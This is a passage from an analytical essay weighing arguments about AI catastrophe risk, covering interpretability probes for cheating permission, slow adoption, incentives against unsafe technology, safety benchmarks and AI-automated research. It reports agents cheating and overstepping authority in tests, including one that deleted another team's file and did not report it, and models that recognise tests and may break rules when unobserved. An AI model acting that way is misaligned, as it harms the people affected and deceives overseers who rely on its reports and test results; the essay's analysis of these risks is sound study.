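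Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast AI companies with air traffic control, which they say investigates every failure in detail. The long reports on the break-ins of 2026 have made that criticism less fair than it was in 2025, but investigators can still find out much less about an AI system's failure than about a plane crash. In one crash report in the supplement, investigators traced an engine failure to fan blade number 13 in the left engine, which had cracked near its root after 32,636 cycles of use. Anthropic, by contrast, could not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

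Interpretability research tries to fill this gap by working out what a model is doing from the activity inside it. In a small example, Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when someone had told Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that it was allowed to cheat. The scale was set so that an agent working alone scored 0 and one with explicit permission scored 1. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, but the result fits the idea that seeing a cheat accepted works like being given permission.

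A developer might be able to use a probe like this to detect that a model is about to break a rule, but can't use it to predict how often a much larger model will do so, or whether that model would resist being switched off. To match the calculation about the atmosphere, researchers would need to show that a takeover requires some internal condition and that the model does not meet it.

Engineers have often made machines safe without a full theory. The Wright brothers found that the published tables of lift were wrong and made their own measurements, and de Havilland misunderstood metal fatigue until after the Comet crashes. These gaps in understanding could be corrected because engineers could try again, so they matter most for systems whose failures might leave no chance to do so. LeCun's proposed design, with objectives and guardrails built in from the start, might be easier to analyse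 than today's models if someone manages to build it.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Other optimists think the five conditions are misleading because they treat AI as a machine that either works or destroys its makers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. AI methods may improve quickly, but people still have to turn them into products and learn to use them.

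Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to check before use. For example, a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

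Safety concerns also slowed the development of driverless cars. Better software let companies test their cars in harder conditions, and the data from those tests helped them improve the software further. But companies could expand the tests only as far as was safe each time, so the process took more than two decades. If AI spreads this gradually into other dangerous jobs, people will have many chances to correct it while the harm is limited.

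For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand and recover from failures. In the earlier example, if resilience cut the chance that a failure is final from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of surviving 100 failures would rise from 37% to about 90%. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

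Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the danger coming mainly from how people use AI, not from how companies develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented it. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they do not try to predict what comes after the fairly advanced AI in their essay. Their argument therefore offers little reassurance about superintelligence to someone who finds it plausible.

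### Incentives to avoid unsafe technology

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that unsafe technologies tend to be self-limiting, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less reason people have to build or use it. A technology can still cause a global disaster, but only if its users gain a lot from it and bear little of the risk, other people bear a great deal of the risk, and its safety improves slowly. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting these conditions, since they may protect a country from invasion while mostly endangering others. Garfinkel finds it much easier to see how AI could do permanent damage if it resembles such weapons than if it spreads gradually through ordinary products.

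The history of nuclear weapons also shows what governments will risk when they feel threatened. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air so that it could retaliate quickly, even though officials knew that some might crash. One crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governed the island, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons but could not enforce this. There was no nuclear explosion, and the United States later relied on missiles and submarines instead. Countries or companies racing to build the most capable AI could expose everyone else to similar risks.

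OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports Garfinkel's argument, because the company gave up a product that it judged unsafe. But it could do that only because the model failed its tests. If an unsafe model passed its tests, the company would have no commercial reason to hold it back.

### Cheap tests and automated research

Testing an AI model costs very little compared with testing an aircraft. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the safety firm Gray Swan began publishing leading models' scores on 17 safety benchmarks in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats or oversteps its authority across repeated runs of 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file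 another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Public scores like these let customers avoid the worst models, which strengthens the incentives that Garfinkel describes. They also show that developers can reduce the rate to a low level, at least under test conditions. However, the model with the best score also shows many signs of recognising tests, so nobody knows how closely its 0.8% rate matches its rate in ordinary use. More test runs would make the figure more precise but would not resolve that uncertainty.

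Optimists also hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. So far there is better evidence that AI speeds up research into making models more capable. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup. It also noted that much of the evidence it had to redact was open to several interpretations.

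AI has been less helpful with work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models have improved most at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use the result for training.

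In safety research, an AI agent can write monitoring software, and people can measure how many planted attacks the software catches. Deciding whether those attacks resemble what a dangerous model would do takes judgement. If AI keeps improving faster at tasks with measurable results than at tasks that require judgement, it could help companies build more capable models sooner without giving them better ways to tell whether the models are safe.

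### Which disagreements are empirical

Several of these disputes are about measurable facts. METR and Naam disagree about how well progress on tests predicts progress on real work, and companies could settle much of this by regularly publishing results from their own projects. Researchers could repeat Vaid's experiments with teams of different models and with tasks other than programming. A company could find out how misleading safety tests are by comparing how often a model breaks rules in tests and in closely monitored ordinary use.

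Whether AI research will speed itself up is also partly an empirical question. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson divides the process into three steps. Better models do more research work, more work produces more progress if there is enough computing power for experiments, and the progress produces better models. METR's findings convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow the second, and that an explosive acceleration is "far from inevitable".

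It is harder to measure whether failures are becoming more difficult to recover from. Companies could record how much harm each incident did, how long it went unnoticed and what it took to repair. A trend over several generations of models would be evidence about which row of the survival table is most accurate, though small failures may be poor evidence about rare ones that could be impossible to recover from.

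The disagreement is partly about words. In the 2023 debate, LeCun suggested that AI poses no existential threat because people will solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. *Munk AI debate* compares this with fires in cities. Fires seldom spread across a whole city now, so an outsider may see little danger while the fire chief has to think about it constantly, even though the two could agree about every fact.

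How much risk to accept is a question of values. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a rocket launch will kill its crew, who have volunteered. Compton's limit on the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 1,000 times stricter, since everyone on Earth would have died. People who agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

Nobody can directly test the claim that the first attempt must succeed without taking the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, but indirect evidence could still change people's minds. Optimists would have a stronger case if, over many generations, models broke fewer rules as they became more capable, including in situations they could not distinguish from real use. Pessimists would have a stronger case if models behaved well in tests but increasingly broke rules when the models seemed likely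 to get away with it.
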